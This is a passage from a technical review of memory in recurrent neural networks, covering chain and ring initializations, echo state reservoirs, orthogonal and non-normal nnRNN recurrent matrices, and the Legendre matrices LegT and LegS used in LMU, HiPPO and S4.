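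The near-optimal network of François and colleagues is very different from a chain. Its eigenvalues lie just inside the unit circle, clustered near 1, so its state consists of modes that decay and rotate slowly. Training a short chain to cover longer lags may well produce similar modes.

### What copying and adding require

The bound does not make the benchmarks impossible, because none requires the network to recall every input. Copy-500 contains ten meaningful symbols followed by blanks. Each symbol is one of eight, so the network must store 30 bits regardless of the delay. A ring of moderate length can circulate the symbols until the network outputs them if blanks write nothing into the state, whereas an open chain must be longer than the delay.

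Addition requires even less. Two units with the rectified linear function, which replaces negative values with zero, solve it exactly. Let v_t be the number and m_t the marker at step t:

u_t = max(0, v_t + m_t − 1)

s_t = max(0, s_(t−1) + u_(t−1))

Because v_t lies between 0 and 1, u_t equals v_t when the marker is 1 and is zero otherwise. The second unit is an integrator with a self-weight of one. It sums the first unit's outputs, so at the end s_t + u_t is the answer for a sequence of any length. If a network that starts as a chain solves addition-750, training may have turned part of it into such an integrator. Its score would not show whether this happened, so copying is a better test of memory for order than addition.

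### A slot for every time step

The N-step limit does not matter if the chain is as long as the sequence. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) built a network whose state has one slot of eight units for each time step. New inputs enter the top slot, and every slot passes its contents down to the next. The recurrent matrix that performs this shift stays fixed, and training adjusts only the input weights, the biases and the readout. For a 250-step addition sequence, the network has 2,000 units.

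The network that started from a chain solved the copy task with delays of 100 and 250 steps and the addition task with sequences of the same lengths. A standard recurrent network and one with an orthogonal recurrent matrix, with the same number of units, failed all four tests. The orthogonal network nearly solved the 100-step copy task during training but then fell back to chance. Each result is an average over three runs.

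Dobson and Ragni attribute the difference to the number of independent input directions that the state preserves. They collected the derivatives of the current state with respect to all past inputs in one matrix and measured its stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In untrained networks with 200 units, the stable rank soon levelled off well below 200 for the standard and orthogonal networks, but grew steadily over all 100 steps for the chain. An orthogonal matrix can thus preserve the size of gradients while the effects of different inputs become hard to tell apart.

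At least one orthogonal matrix would do equally well on this task. Linking the last slot back to the first would turn the chain into a ring, whose matrix is orthogonal and normal. The first input reaches the last slot only at the final step, and the slots ahead of it contain zeros, so the new link would carry only zeros until the sequence ended. Every state, output and gradient would be identical. The chain therefore succeeds in this experiment because it keeps the inputs apart, as the ring would. The network also avoids the hard part of recurrent memory, which is deciding what to keep when the state is smaller than the sequence.

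### The wave RNN

Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023), in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, trained networks that start as rings. They took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers have recorded waves of activity travelling across the cortex and suggested that these waves store recent events. The hidden state of their wave RNN consists of several rings, called channels. Each unit receives input from itself and its two neighbours, and every unit in a ring uses the same three weights. Further weights can connect the channels. Before training, each unit copies one of its neighbours, and the input enters each ring at a single unit.

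Their main baseline was a network with a full recurrent matrix initialized to the identity, like one of Orhan and Pitkow's networks. On the copy task, a wave RNN with six rings of 100 units reached a loss more than five orders of magnitude lower than the identity network at delays of 0, 30 and 80 steps. It could also copy after 480 steps, whereas the identity network became unreliable beyond about ten. The identity network still performed worse when enlarged to 625 units, which gave it a state of similar size and far more parameters.

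On the addition task, the wave RNN needed far fewer training iterations. The best runs of each network compare as follows:

| Sequence length | Identity network | Wave RNN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 700 | not solved in 60,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | not solved in 60,000 | 2,000 |

The identity network starts with the self-weights of 1 that the two-unit solution needs, but it still learned more slowly than the wave RNN. The two networks were less evenly matched here than in the copying comparison, though. Both had about 10,300 parameters, but sharing weights around the ring let the wave RNN have 27 rings of 100 units. Its state therefore held 2,700 values, compared with 100 for the identity network.

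The results on images were mixed. Averaged over three runs, the wave RNN classified 96.6% of the permuted digits correctly, compared with 90.9% for the identity network. With the pixels in their normal order, it learned faster at first but was slightly less accurate, at 97.3% against 98.2%. In a harder task, where the network reads a small colour photograph row by row and then has to ignore noise until step 1,000, the wave RNN reached 54.7% and the identity network 51.8%. The best of the more elaborate recurrent networks that Keller and colleagues list reached 60.5%.

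Two further tests examined whether the wave RNN merely stores the pixels for its readout. When only the readout was trained, the wave RNN classified 89.0% of the digits correctly with the pixels in normal order, compared with 44.3% for the identity network, so the ring preserves a good deal of usable information before any training. A linear classifier with direct access to all the pixels reached 92.4%, while the best fully trained wave RNN reached 97.6%, so the trained network must process the pixels as well as store them.

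Keller and colleagues also removed parts of the design and repeated the copy task. These are the mean squared errors for a delay of 30 steps:

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Wave RNN | 8 × 10^−11 |
| Without the single entry point for the input | 4 × 10^−10 |
| Without the shift initialization | 7 × 10^−4 |
| Full matrix, starting as the identity | 2 × 10^−3 |
| Full matrix, starting as a ring | 2 × 10^−7 |
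| Full matrix, starting as a ring with a single entry point | 1 × 10^−6 |

The shift initialization matters most. It also lowers the error with a full matrix, by a factor of 10,000 at this delay and about 50 at a delay of 80. The choice of input weights makes little difference to the wave RNN. This fits the theory for normal matrices, in which the total Fisher memory is the same for every input direction, although these networks are nonlinear and noise-free.

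### Transport without non-normality

The ring and the identity are both normal, so non-normality cannot explain why the ring is a better starting point. The wave RNN's success instead supports the idea that sequential transport, which rings and chains share, is useful. Training also cannot turn the ring into a chain, because the wave RNN uses the same weights all the way round. Such a matrix is called circulant, and all circulant matrices are normal. A wave RNN with one channel therefore stays normal throughout training, and one with several channels can become non-normal only through the weights that connect the channels.

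The closing link gives the ring an advantage over an open chain on long tasks. Keller and colleagues report that a wave RNN with 49 hidden units and six channels solved the copy task with a delay of 1,000 steps. Even if each channel had 49 units, the total would be 294, too few to hold anything for 1,000 steps without loops. Larger rings usually did better, which Keller and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training small ones.

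On shorter tasks, the link that closes the ring may have no effect. A copy sequence with a delay of 80 has 100 steps in total, and the rings in the ablation experiments had 100 units. If the input enters at one point, the first symbol reaches the last unit just as the sequence ends, so an open chain would go through the same states at the start of training. These experiments therefore test chain initialization as much as ring initialization, and their results are consistent with Orhan and Pitkow's conclusion that a shift is a better start than the identity. None of the experiments compared a trained open chain with a trained ring of equal length on sequences with more steps than either network has units, which would be needed to separate the two.

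### Delay lines and rings as fixed reservoirs

The direct comparisons come from echo state networks, whose fixed recurrent part is called a reservoir. *Minimum Complexity Echo State Network* (Rodan and Tiňo, 2011) compared the usual random reservoir with a delay line, a delay line with feedback, and a ring. All links within a delay line or ring had the same weight, and the input reached every unit with equal strength but varying sign.

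One of their measures was memory capacity. For each delay k of at least one step, a linear readout is trained to reproduce the input from k steps ago, and the squared correlation between its output and the true input is a score between 0 and 1. Memory capacity is the sum of these scores over all delays. For independent inputs, it cannot exceed the number of units N. Rodan and Tiňo proved that a linear ring with link weight r has capacity N − (1 − r^(2N)), provided that the rotated copies of its input weights are linearly independent. This lies between N − 1 and N. An open chain can reach N − 1, because one of its N units holds the current input, which does not count.

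The table gives their average memory capacity (higher is better) and their average prediction errors on two real datasets (lower is better).

| Test | Delay line | With feedback | Ring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity, 20 linear units | 19.44 | 18.42 | 19.48 | 18.25 |
| Radar echoes, five steps ahead | 0.0293 | 0.0296 | 0.0291 | 0.0301 |
| Sunspot numbers, one step ahead | 0.1039 | 0.1040 | 0.1039 | 0.1042 |

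The delay line and the ring performed almost equally well. On other data, the delay line was best at recovering a signal from a distorted communication channel, with the ring second. The ring was best, or statistically no worse than the best, on three artificial series that require a memory of 10 or 20 steps. Rodan and Tiňo remark that, according to Ganguli and colleagues, the linear ring should be inferior because it is normal, yet it did no worse than the non-normal reservoirs. They also tried choosing the input weights according to the Fisher theory, but this did not improve the results.

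This is consistent with the theory, in which a chain's advantage depends on noise inside the network and on suitable input weights. These reservoirs had no internal noise apart from rounding errors, and their usual input weights had random signs on every unit.

The memory test was also a weak comparison of open and closed chains. The link weight was 0.5, so a signal shrank to about a millionth of its original size after one trip around the ring of 20 units. The ring was therefore almost an open chain, and its theoretical capacity exceeds 19 by only about 10^−12. The measured values of 19.44 and 19.48 are somewhat above the theoretical 19, and they differ by far less than the run-to-run variation.

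The same problem affects a much larger comparison. *Minimal Deterministic Echo State Networks Outperform Random Reservoirs in Learning Chaotic Dynamics* tested ten simple layouts with 300 units on 91 chaotic systems. Each network continued a time series by feeding its own predictions back in, and was scored on the error in the result's fractal dimension, which describes the geometry of the long-run behaviour. A ring with extra shortcuts had the lowest median error, 0.34. The plain delay line came second with 0.41, ahead of the plain ring, and the random reservoir had 0.57.

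All link weights in the simple layouts were 0.1. Closing the delay line into a ring adds a tenth of the last unit's value to the first unit, and this contribution shrinks at least tenfold with every further link. It would noticeably affect only the first few of the 300 units, so the delay line's lead over the ring is not evidence about long memories. The simple layouts also had a constant input to every unit and a wider choice of regularization strengths for the readout, which complicates the comparison with random reservoirs.

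Later work has concentrated on rings. Li, Fong and Tino (2024), in *Simple Cycle Reservoirs are Universal*, prove that ring reservoirs can approximate any time-invariant filter in which the influence of old inputs gradually fades. Ring matrices are normal, so approximating such a filter does not require a non-normal matrix, given enough units and a suitable readout. The result does not show how many units are needed or how well the filter withstands noise.

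In *Reservoir Memory Networks* (2024), Gallicchio and Ceni used a linear ring only as a memory that fed a separate nonlinear reservoir. Over 13 classification datasets, this design had an average rank of 2.15 among seven models, close to the 2.08 for a version that replaced the ring with a Legendre matrix. The reservoirs without a separate memory had average ranks between 4.6 and 5.9. On handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, the ring version reached 94% accuracy, and the best reservoir without a separate memory reached 87%. Gallicchio and Ceni did not test an open chain, so their results show that a separate linear memory helps but not whether a chain would work better than a ring.

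## Training experiments that constrain the recurrent matrix

A chain initialization determines only where training starts, but other researchers have restricted the recurrent matrix throughout training. Most required it to be orthogonal or unitary (the complex-number equivalent of orthogonal). Kerg and colleagues relaxed this requirement so that a network could also learn chain-like links, and compared the result with orthogonal networks.

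### What orthogonality guarantees and forbids

Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015) proved in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* that gradients cannot explode if the recurrent matrix is orthogonal and the slopes of f never exceed one. At each backward step, the matrix preserves the length of the error signal and the slopes cannot increase it.

Gradients can still vanish because the slope of tanh is below one almost everywhere. *Learning Unitary Operators with Help From u(n)* (2016) offsets this by multiplying the unitary matrix by a constant. Arjovsky and colleagues instead used modReLU, a nonlinearity that changes the size of a complex number by a learned amount but keeps its angle. The amount starts at zero, so the network is linear when training begins.

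An ordinary gradient step would make a unitary recurrent matrix non-unitary. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this by building the matrix as a product of simple unitary matrices, such as reflections and Fourier transforms, so that any setting of the parameters gives a unitary matrix. Their network solved the copy task with delays of up to 500 steps, whereas an LSTM did better than a memoryless guess only at a delay of 100 steps. The two networks performed similarly on the addition task.

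All singular values of an orthogonal matrix are one, so it cannot amplify or shrink a state, even for a single step. For some networks, this constraint only increases the number of units needed. *Input-Output Equivalence of Unitary and Contractive RNNs* (2019) proves that if a network with rectified linear units has a recurrent matrix that shrinks every state, a unitary network with at most twice as many units produces identical outputs on bounded inputs. In some cases, twice as many units are necessary. The theorem does not cover networks that amplify states, such as a chain with weights of 1.5.

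Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, tested how strict the constraint should be. They let the singular values vary within a margin around one. For example, a margin of 0.1 allows values from 0.9 to 1.1. Their tasks included the permuted digits and predicting the next character of English sentences, which is scored in bits per character, where lower is better.

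| Margin | Permuted digits | Sentences up to 75 characters | Sentences up to 300 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (orthogonal) | 83.6% | 2.16 bits | 2.20 bits |
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 2.12 bits | 2.24 bits |
| 1 | 90.8% | 2.06 bits | 2.36 bits |

The looser matrices seem to have improved results on digits mainly by compensating for the shrinkage caused by tanh, so the improvement probably has little to do with non-normality. When Vorontsov and colleagues multiplied the input to tanh by 1.05, a strictly orthogonal network came close to the best result. With a nonlinearity that preserves length, all margins did equally well.

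A margin on the singular values of the recurrent matrix limits how far they can move from 1. On text, a wide margin helped with short sentences and hurt with long ones. On a copy task with a delay of 10,000 steps, margins above 0.001 slowed learning. The margin limits growth in a single step, but growth can still compound over many steps. For example, a margin of 0.1 permits an eigenvalue of 1.1, which allows exponential growth.

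### The nnRNN

Kerg and colleagues controlled the eigenvalues and left the singular values free. Their nnRNN stores the recurrent matrix in its Schur form:

W = P(Λ + T)P'

A method developed for orthogonal networks keeps P orthogonal during training. Λ consists of N/2 blocks along the diagonal, each of which rotates a pair of coordinates by an angle θ and rescales it by γ:

```
γ cos θ   −γ sin θ
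γ sin θ    γ cos θ
```

The eigenvalues of such a block have modulus γ. Training can set θ to any value, but a penalty proportional to (1 − γ)² pulls γ towards one. Training can also adjust the one-way links in T, which all lie below the diagonal, with only a weak penalty on their size. The matrix starts out orthogonal, so any non-normality has to come from training.

The method controls the eigenvalues less tightly than this description suggests. Kerg and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on γ separately for each task, choosing values from 0.0001 to 1. Their formula also allows T to have an entry t inside each block, which changes the product of the block's two eigenvalues from γ² to γ² + γt sin θ, so γ is their exact modulus only when t is zero.

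An orthogonal matrix has N(N − 1)/2 free parameters. T and the values of γ add N²/2, or 524,288 for 1,024 units. The angles bring the nnRNN's total to N² recurrent parameters, as many as an unrestricted matrix has. Running the nnRNN takes about as much computation as running an ordinary recurrent network, but each training update also multiplies P, Λ + T and P' together, which takes on the order of N³ operations.

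The nnRNN starts far from an open chain, whose eigenvalues are all zero. If T has no entries inside the blocks, the eigenvalues are zero only when every γ is zero, which the penalty opposes. If T does have entries there, γ can stay at one, but every block then needs a matching angle θ and entry t, such as θ = 90° and t = −γ. By contrast, a chain whose stages also hold and rotate their contents needs only links between the blocks.

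Holding extends memory past the N-step limit. In a chain with self-weight d on every unit and links of weight 1, a pulse can wait at a unit before moving on. After k steps, the part that has reached the last unit has size

C(k, N − 1) d^(k − N + 1)

where C(k, N − 1) counts the ways to choose which steps are moves and which are waits. With 100 units and d = 0.2, each unit holds the pulse for 1.25 steps on average, and the signal in the last unit peaks after about 123 steps. It then fades, because each further wait multiplies it by 0.2. With moduli near one, as in the nnRNN, it can persist much longer.

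### The two propositions

Kerg and colleagues' first proposition gives a lower bound on the Fisher memory J(k) of chains with additional one-way links. The bound is the plain chain's J(k) divided by σ^(2(N−1)), where σ measures the departure from a plain chain and equals 1 if there is none. The bound is weak for long chains. With N = 100 units, σ = 1.01 already reduces it about sevenfold.

In one example, Kerg and colleagues added links of weight 0.005 throughout the triangle of a 100-unit chain with weights of 1. For this matrix, σ is at least 1.24, and the proposition's guarantee shrinks by a factor of more than 10^18. Yet the total memory they computed rose slightly, from 5.19 to 5.30. The calculation is therefore much better evidence that extra links do little harm than the proposition is.

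The second proposition limits how fast gradients can grow when all eigenvalues have modulus one. The smallest example has two units with self-weights of 1 and a link of weight x from the first to the second:

```
1  0                            1   0
x  1    to the power t equals   tx  1
```

The link's contribution grows in proportion to t. With x = 0.5, it reaches 150 after 300 steps, whereas a single unit with a self-weight of 1.05 would grow by a factor of about 2.3 million. The linear growth also requires the eigenvalues to be equal. If the second self-weight is −1 instead, the square of the matrix is the identity, so the link's contribution doesn't accumulate.

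For larger triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal and x in every other position of the triangle, Kerg and colleagues proved that the entry linking units l places apart grows no faster than t^l, a polynomial whose degree can be as high as N − 1. In a chain with self-weights of 1 and link weights x, the effects of a pulse on all units after t steps add up to (1 + x)^t as long as t is smaller than N, so the total grows exponentially. With x = 0.1 and 300 steps, it is about 2.6 × 10^12. The language experiments below used 1,024 units and at most 300 steps, so the polynomial limit alone does little to restrict growth in them.

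A nonlinearity weakens the guarantee further. Take the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 0). Both eigenvalues are one, and its powers grow only linearly. But if the second unit has slope zero and the first has slope one, only the first unit's self-weight of 2 still carries the gradient, which doubles at every step. With an orthogonal matrix, the gradient cannot grow as long as every slope is at most one.

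### Storage and continuous prediction

Kerg and colleagues used two storage tasks, copying with a delay of 200 steps (128 units) and classifying permuted digits (512 units). The nnRNN matched the orthogonal networks on both and learned as quickly. An ordinary recurrent network failed at copying, and an LSTM performed poorly.

The third task was next-character prediction on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Training sent gradients back through 150 or 300 steps. The table gives bits per character, averaged over five runs, for the nnRNN, expRNN (the best orthogonal network), and a network with an unrestricted matrix that started out orthogonal.

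| Network | 1,024 units, 150 steps | 1,024 units, 300 steps | Equal parameters, 150 steps | Equal parameters, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| expRNN | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| nnRNN | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.49 |

The nnRNN beats expRNN by 0.04 and 0.06 bits when both have the same number of units, and by 0.02 and 0.03 bits when expRNN has 1,386 units, which gives it as many parameters as the nnRNN. About half of the lead therefore comes from the nnRNN's extra parameters. An LSTM with 1,024 units, which has four recurrent matrices instead of one, reached 1.37 bits.

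Predicting text may also require a network to forget, which is difficult with an orthogonal matrix but easy with γ below one. Kerg and colleagues tested this by fixing every γ at one. The successful runs scored 1.46 and 1.49, equal to or slightly better than the standard nnRNN. The improvement over expRNN therefore seems to come from T. But one of five runs failed with 150 steps and two of five failed with 300, so non-normal links make training less stable. With γ fixed at 0.958, no run failed and the scores matched those of the standard version. Kerg and colleagues did not test a network with free γ and no T, which would have shown how much forgetting alone contributes.

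The nnRNN paper attributes the network's advantage to expressivity, meaning the range of matrices it can represent. Expressivity may explain its lead over expRNN, but not its larger lead over the unrestricted network, which has the same number of parameters and can represent every matrix the nnRNN can. The Schur form must have produced that larger lead by making good solutions easier to find.

T therefore helped when the network had to compute an output at every step, but not when it mainly had to store inputs. This is consistent with Kerg and colleagues' finding that T was nearly empty after training on the copy task. The evidence that T helps comes from a single language benchmark.

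A later experiment supports the part about storage. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, trained tanh networks to read eight patterns and then reproduce them repeatedly without further input. A 72-unit network with almost no non-normal links did this perfectly. A network with an unrestricted matrix that started out orthogonal also did it perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 63% when Dräger removed one group of its non-normal links. A trained network may therefore depend on non-normal links for a task that does not require them.

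### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Training can be difficult even when gradients are stable. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, describe another problem, which they call the curse of memory. A network applies the same weights at every step, so the longer it remembers, the more a small change in a weight affects its state.

For a single unit with self-weight λ and independent random inputs of variance 1, their formulas give the following mean squares:

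| Self-weight λ | State | Derivative of the state with respect to λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 250,000 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 250 million |

The unit is stable in every row, and no error signal grows as it travels backwards. But at λ = 0.99, changing λ by 0.001 typically shifts the state by about 0.5. Orthogonal matrices have the same problem. If a rotation angle is off by 0.01 radians, the error adds up to 3 radians after 300 steps, which is almost half a turn. The nnRNN learns its angles freely, while its penalty pulls the moduli towards one, where this sensitivity is greatest.

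Zucchet and Orvieto trained linear networks with 64 units to imitate randomly generated linear networks with 10 units. Networks with a full recurrent matrix did worse than a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a state-space layer with a diagonal complex state matrix and about a tenth as many parameters. The gap grew as the memory of the imitated networks got longer. With eigenvalues of modulus about 0.99, restricting the full matrix to small blocks along the diagonal removed most of the gap.

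Zucchet and Orvieto attribute this to how common optimizers work. Each entry of a full matrix usually affects all the eigenvalues, so the sensitivity is spread over all the weights, whereas a block-diagonal matrix concentrates it in a few. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can then take small steps for those few weights and larger ones elsewhere. The nnRNN also gives each pair of eigenvalues its own parameters, which may partly explain why it trained better than the unrestricted network, though Zucchet and Orvieto did not test a Schur form.

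The open chain is an exception to the curse. An input passes each link at most once, so a small change ε in any one entry of the matrix alters each affected unit by only ε times a single past input. This holds even for a chain of 100 units, which retains inputs for about as long as a single unit with a self-weight of 0.99. Zucchet and Orvieto's analysis of full matrices assumes that the matrix has enough eigenvectors to span the space, and an open chain's matrix does not. Their theory also covers only linear networks, and it addresses only how hard they are to train, not how much a trained network can remember.

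### Later uses of the Schur form

After the nnRNN, much of the work on orthogonal recurrence moved to linear layers. *RotRNN* (2024), which uses rotation matrices in a linear layer, gives a practical reason. Linear layers can process many steps in parallel during training, while a nonlinear network has to compute its states one after another. *HadamRNN* (2025), which uses orthogonal matrices with only two or three distinct values, argues that linear recurrence is better for tasks that demand strong memorization. Nonlinear unitary networks are still used, for example as memory for reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026).

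The recent method most similar to the nnRNN uses the Schur form to keep the network stable. In *A Novel Schur Decomposition-Based Weight Projection Method for Stable State-Space Neural-Network Architectures*, Vanegas, Lensu and Ruiz (2026) trained linear state-space layers to model physical systems such as motors and robots. After each update, their method moves any eigenvalue outside the unit circle to a stable value and does not change the one-way links between blocks. It was about as accurate as rival methods and needed fewer passes through the data than training with a penalty on instability. Because the method allows eigenvalues exactly on the unit circle, one-way links can still produce linear growth, as in the two-unit example.

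*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) also supports controlling eigenvalues rather than singular values. In networks that solve a problem by applying one operation repeatedly, limiting the largest eigenvalue modulus helped, while the largest singular value was not a useful target. The successful networks were strongly non-normal, but so was one that failed.

*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) builds its state matrix from the orthogonal factor and the rotations but drops T, because its method requires a normal matrix. Linear layers may not need T either, because any linear state-space model has, after an arbitrarily small perturbation, an equivalent with a block-diagonal state matrix. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) proves this, starting from the Schur form. The change of coordinates moves the effect of the one-way links into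 the input and output weights.

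## The Legendre matrices of LMU and HiPPO

A chain of N units stores the last N inputs, one per unit, so a longer memory needs more units. This is wasteful if the signal changes smoothly, because a few numbers that describe the shape of its past can replace thousands of samples. *Legendre Memory Units* (Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith, 2019) introduced a recurrent network, the LMU, whose memory summarises a sliding window in this way. *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) generalised the idea and added a summary of the entire past. Its sliding-window matrix is called LegT and its whole-past matrix is called LegS. Both are non-normal, but only LegS passes information strictly one way.

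### A running summary of the past

The summary consists of coefficients of Legendre polynomials. The first three are 1, z and (3z² − 1)/2, for z between −1 and 1. Legendre polynomials are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero over this range. Multiplying the polynomial of degree n by √(2n+1) makes its mean square equal to 1.

A stretch of signal is summarised on an interval that runs from its oldest moment, at z = −1, to the present, at z = 1. The coefficient c_n is the average of the product of the signal and the scaled polynomial of degree n. The first coefficient, c_0, is the signal's mean; c_1 measures its trend and c_2 its curvature. The sum of the polynomials, each multiplied by its coefficient, is the polynomial of degree below N that best approximates the signal.

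The difficulty is to keep the coefficients up to date without storing the signal. Both matrices do this within a continuous-time state-space model:

dx/dt = A x + B u

The state x holds the coefficients, and u is the input. Running the model in steps of length Δ requires discretizing it. The simplest method, forward Euler, gives the state matrix W = I + ΔA. The bilinear method is more accurate and gives W = (I − ΔA/2)^(−1)(I + ΔA/2). With either method, W is normal exactly when A is, and triangular if A is. For small steps, an eigenvalue λ of A becomes roughly e^(Δλ), so a negative real part corresponds to a modulus below one, and a small Δ puts the eigenvalues close to one.

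### LegT: a sliding window

Voelker and colleagues started from a pure delay, a system that outputs the input from θ seconds ago. For a sampled signal, a chain with one unit per time step does this exactly. *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (2021) points out that a perfect delay in continuous time needs a state of infinite size, so a finite system can only approximate it. Voelker and colleagues used Padé approximants, which replace the delay's frequency response e^(−θs) with a ratio of two polynomials. In suitable coordinates, the state of the resulting system holds the Legendre coefficients of the last θ seconds of input.

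Gu and colleagues derived the same matrix directly from the window. As the window moves forward, a new value enters at the front, the oldest value leaves at the back, and the values in between move back relative to the polynomials. The effect of this movement depends on the slopes of the polynomials. The slope of a Legendre polynomial is a combination of lower-degree Legendre polynomials, so the movement creates links only from lower-order coefficients to higher-order ones.

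As the window slides forward, the update must remove the input from θ seconds ago, which the model has not stored. LegT estimates this input from all the current coefficients, so higher-order coefficients affect lower-order ones and the matrix is not triangular.

Stöckel (2021), in *Constructing Dampened LTI Systems Generating Polynomial Bases*, writes LegT as the difference of two matrices that correspond to these two effects. With four coefficients, a window of length 1 and his scaling of the coefficients, they are:

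```
LegT                generator         erasure
-1 -3 -5 -7         0  0  0  0        1  3  5  7
 1 -3 -5 -7    =    2  0  0  0   -    1  3  5  7
-1  3 -5 -7         0  6  0  0        1  3  5  7
 1 -3  5 -7         2  0 10  0        1  3  5  7
```

The generator is strictly triangular, so all its eigenvalues are zero, like those of a chain. On its own, its response to a pulse traces the Legendre polynomials exactly during the window, then grows without limit. The erasure matrix has rank one. It computes one number, the estimate of the departing value, and subtracts it from every coefficient. Stöckel shows that if a perfect delay line supplied the departing value, the response would drop to zero exactly at the end of the window. With the estimate, the response ripples slightly and fades out gradually after the window ends.

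For coefficients of the scaled polynomials, the entries of LegT, with n and k starting from 0, are

A_nk = −√(2n+1) √(2k+1)/θ if k ≤ n

A_nk = −(−1)^(n−k) √(2n+1) √(2k+1)/θ if k > n

and the input weights are B_n = √(2n+1)/θ. At size 2 with θ = 1, the rows are (−1, √3) and (−√3, −3). Each coefficient affects the other, and the eigenvalues are the complex pair −2 ± i√2.

### LegS: the whole past

For LegS, Gu and colleagues gave equal weight to everything from the start of the signal to the present time t. Nothing ever leaves this window, so there is nothing to estimate. When a new value arrives, the older values count for less in the average and move to an earlier relative position in the lengthening window. Both effects involve only a coefficient itself and those of lower order. The result is

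t dc/dt = A c + B f

where f is the signal, B_n = √(2n+1), and

A_nk = −√(2n+1) √(2k+1) if k < n

A_nk = −(n+1) if k = n

A_nk = 0 if k > n

Written out, the first three equations are:

t dc_0/dt = f − c_0

t dc_1/dt = √3 (f − c_0) − 2c_1

t dc_2/dt = √5 (f − c_0 − √3 c_1) − 3c_2

The first equation moves the mean towards the new value. In the second, the trend responds to the difference between the new value and the mean. The third uses the difference between the new value and c_0 + √3 c_1, which is the present value on the best straight-line fit to the past. Each coefficient thus responds to the difference between the new input and the value predicted from the lower-order coefficients, and also decays at its own rate.

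LegS is therefore a one-way cascade, like a chain, but with skips, since the mean feeds every other coefficient directly. Later coefficients don't affect earlier ones, so adding a coefficient to LegS leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas adding one to LegT changes them all because the estimate of the departing value uses every coefficient.

The two matrices are easy to confuse. In *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) call LegS "the HiPPO matrix" and mislabel it as LegT in one proof.

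### Where the factor 1/t goes

Solving the LegS equation for dc/dt puts a factor of 1/t in front of A and B, so each new input changes the summary less as the past gets longer. In *HiPPO*, Gu and colleagues proved that the influence of an old input falls only in proportion to 1/t, whereas in an ordinary stable linear network it falls exponentially. They also proved that playing the same signal at a different speed gives the same coefficients.

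S4, the sequence model that Gu, Goel and Ré introduced, needs a state matrix that stays constant over time so that it can process a whole sequence as a single convolution during training. It uses LegS as its starting matrix but drops the factor 1/t. Using LegS without this factor had no mathematical justification until Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) provided one in *How to Train Your HiPPO*.

The substitution s = ln t shows why it works. Since t dc/dt equals dc/ds, the equation becomes dc/ds = A c + B f, with constant matrices. The time-invariant layer is therefore the original LegS system in logarithmic time. An input of age τ in logarithmic time sits at a fraction e^(−τ) of the original window, measured from its start. The layer gives this input the weight e^(−τ) and represents it with Legendre polynomials in e^(−τ).

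Without the factor 1/t, c_0 is an exponentially weighted moving average instead of the mean of the whole past. S4 initializes Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, which corresponds to time constants of 1,000 to 10 steps. Dropping 1/t removes the equal weighting of the past and the independence from the input's speed, so Δ has to suit the task.

### How non-normal LegS is

At size 2, the rows of LegS are (−1, 0) and (−√3, −2). It does not commute with its transpose:

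```
A A' =   1   √3        A' A =   4    2√3
         √3   7                2√3    4
```

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, with eigenvectors (1, −√3) and (0, 1). The lines along these eigenvectors are 30 degrees apart, compared with 90 degrees for a symmetric matrix. The squared entries of A add up to 8 and the squared eigenvalues to 5, so the Henrici index is √3, which is also the size of the single one-way link.

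The HiPPO-LegS matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which run from −1 to −N in steps of one at size N. As N increases, the combined size of the one-way links grows faster than that of the eigenvalues, and the normalised Henrici index rises from 0.61 at size 2 to 0.995 at size 64. The angle between the eigenvectors of the two fastest modes falls from 14.5 degrees at size 3 to less than half a degree at size 64.

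In their S4 paper, Gu and colleagues derived all the eigenvectors of the LegS matrix. After a rescaling of the coefficients, they are the columns of a matrix whose entries are binomial coefficients. The largest entries are about 2^(4N/3), which exceeds 10^24 when N = 64. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so converting to eigenvector coordinates and back would mean adding and subtracting enormous numbers and losing the answer to rounding errors. LegS has N distinct eigenvalues and can be diagonalized in principle, but these errors make diagonalizing it on a computer useless.

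### Why the state does not grow

A matrix this far from normal might be expected to amplify strongly, but LegS does not. Let p be the vector with entries p_n = √(2n+1), which for LegS is the same as B. The symmetric part of A is the average of A and its transpose. Its diagonal entries are −(n+1), which equals −½(1 + p_n²), and its other entries are −½ p_n p_k. In matrix form,

½(A + A') = −½(I + pp')

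With no input, the squared length of the state therefore changes at the rate

d‖x‖²/dt = x'(A + A')x = −‖x‖² − (p'x)²

Neither term on the right can be positive, so the state's length always shrinks, at least as fast as e^(−t/2). In terms of Fish and Bollt's test, the symmetric part has no positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvalues are −½, repeated N − 1 times, and −½(1 + N²).

The quantity p'x is the summary's value for the signal at the present moment. When it is zero, the state initially decays at a rate of only ½, although the slowest eigenvalue is −1. At size 2, the state (√3/2, −1/2) has this property, and its length falls from 1 to 0.52 after one unit of time. Under a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues, the length would be at most 0.37. In the long run, the length of the LegS state approaches about 1.73e^(−t). Non-normality thus delays the decay but never makes the state grow.

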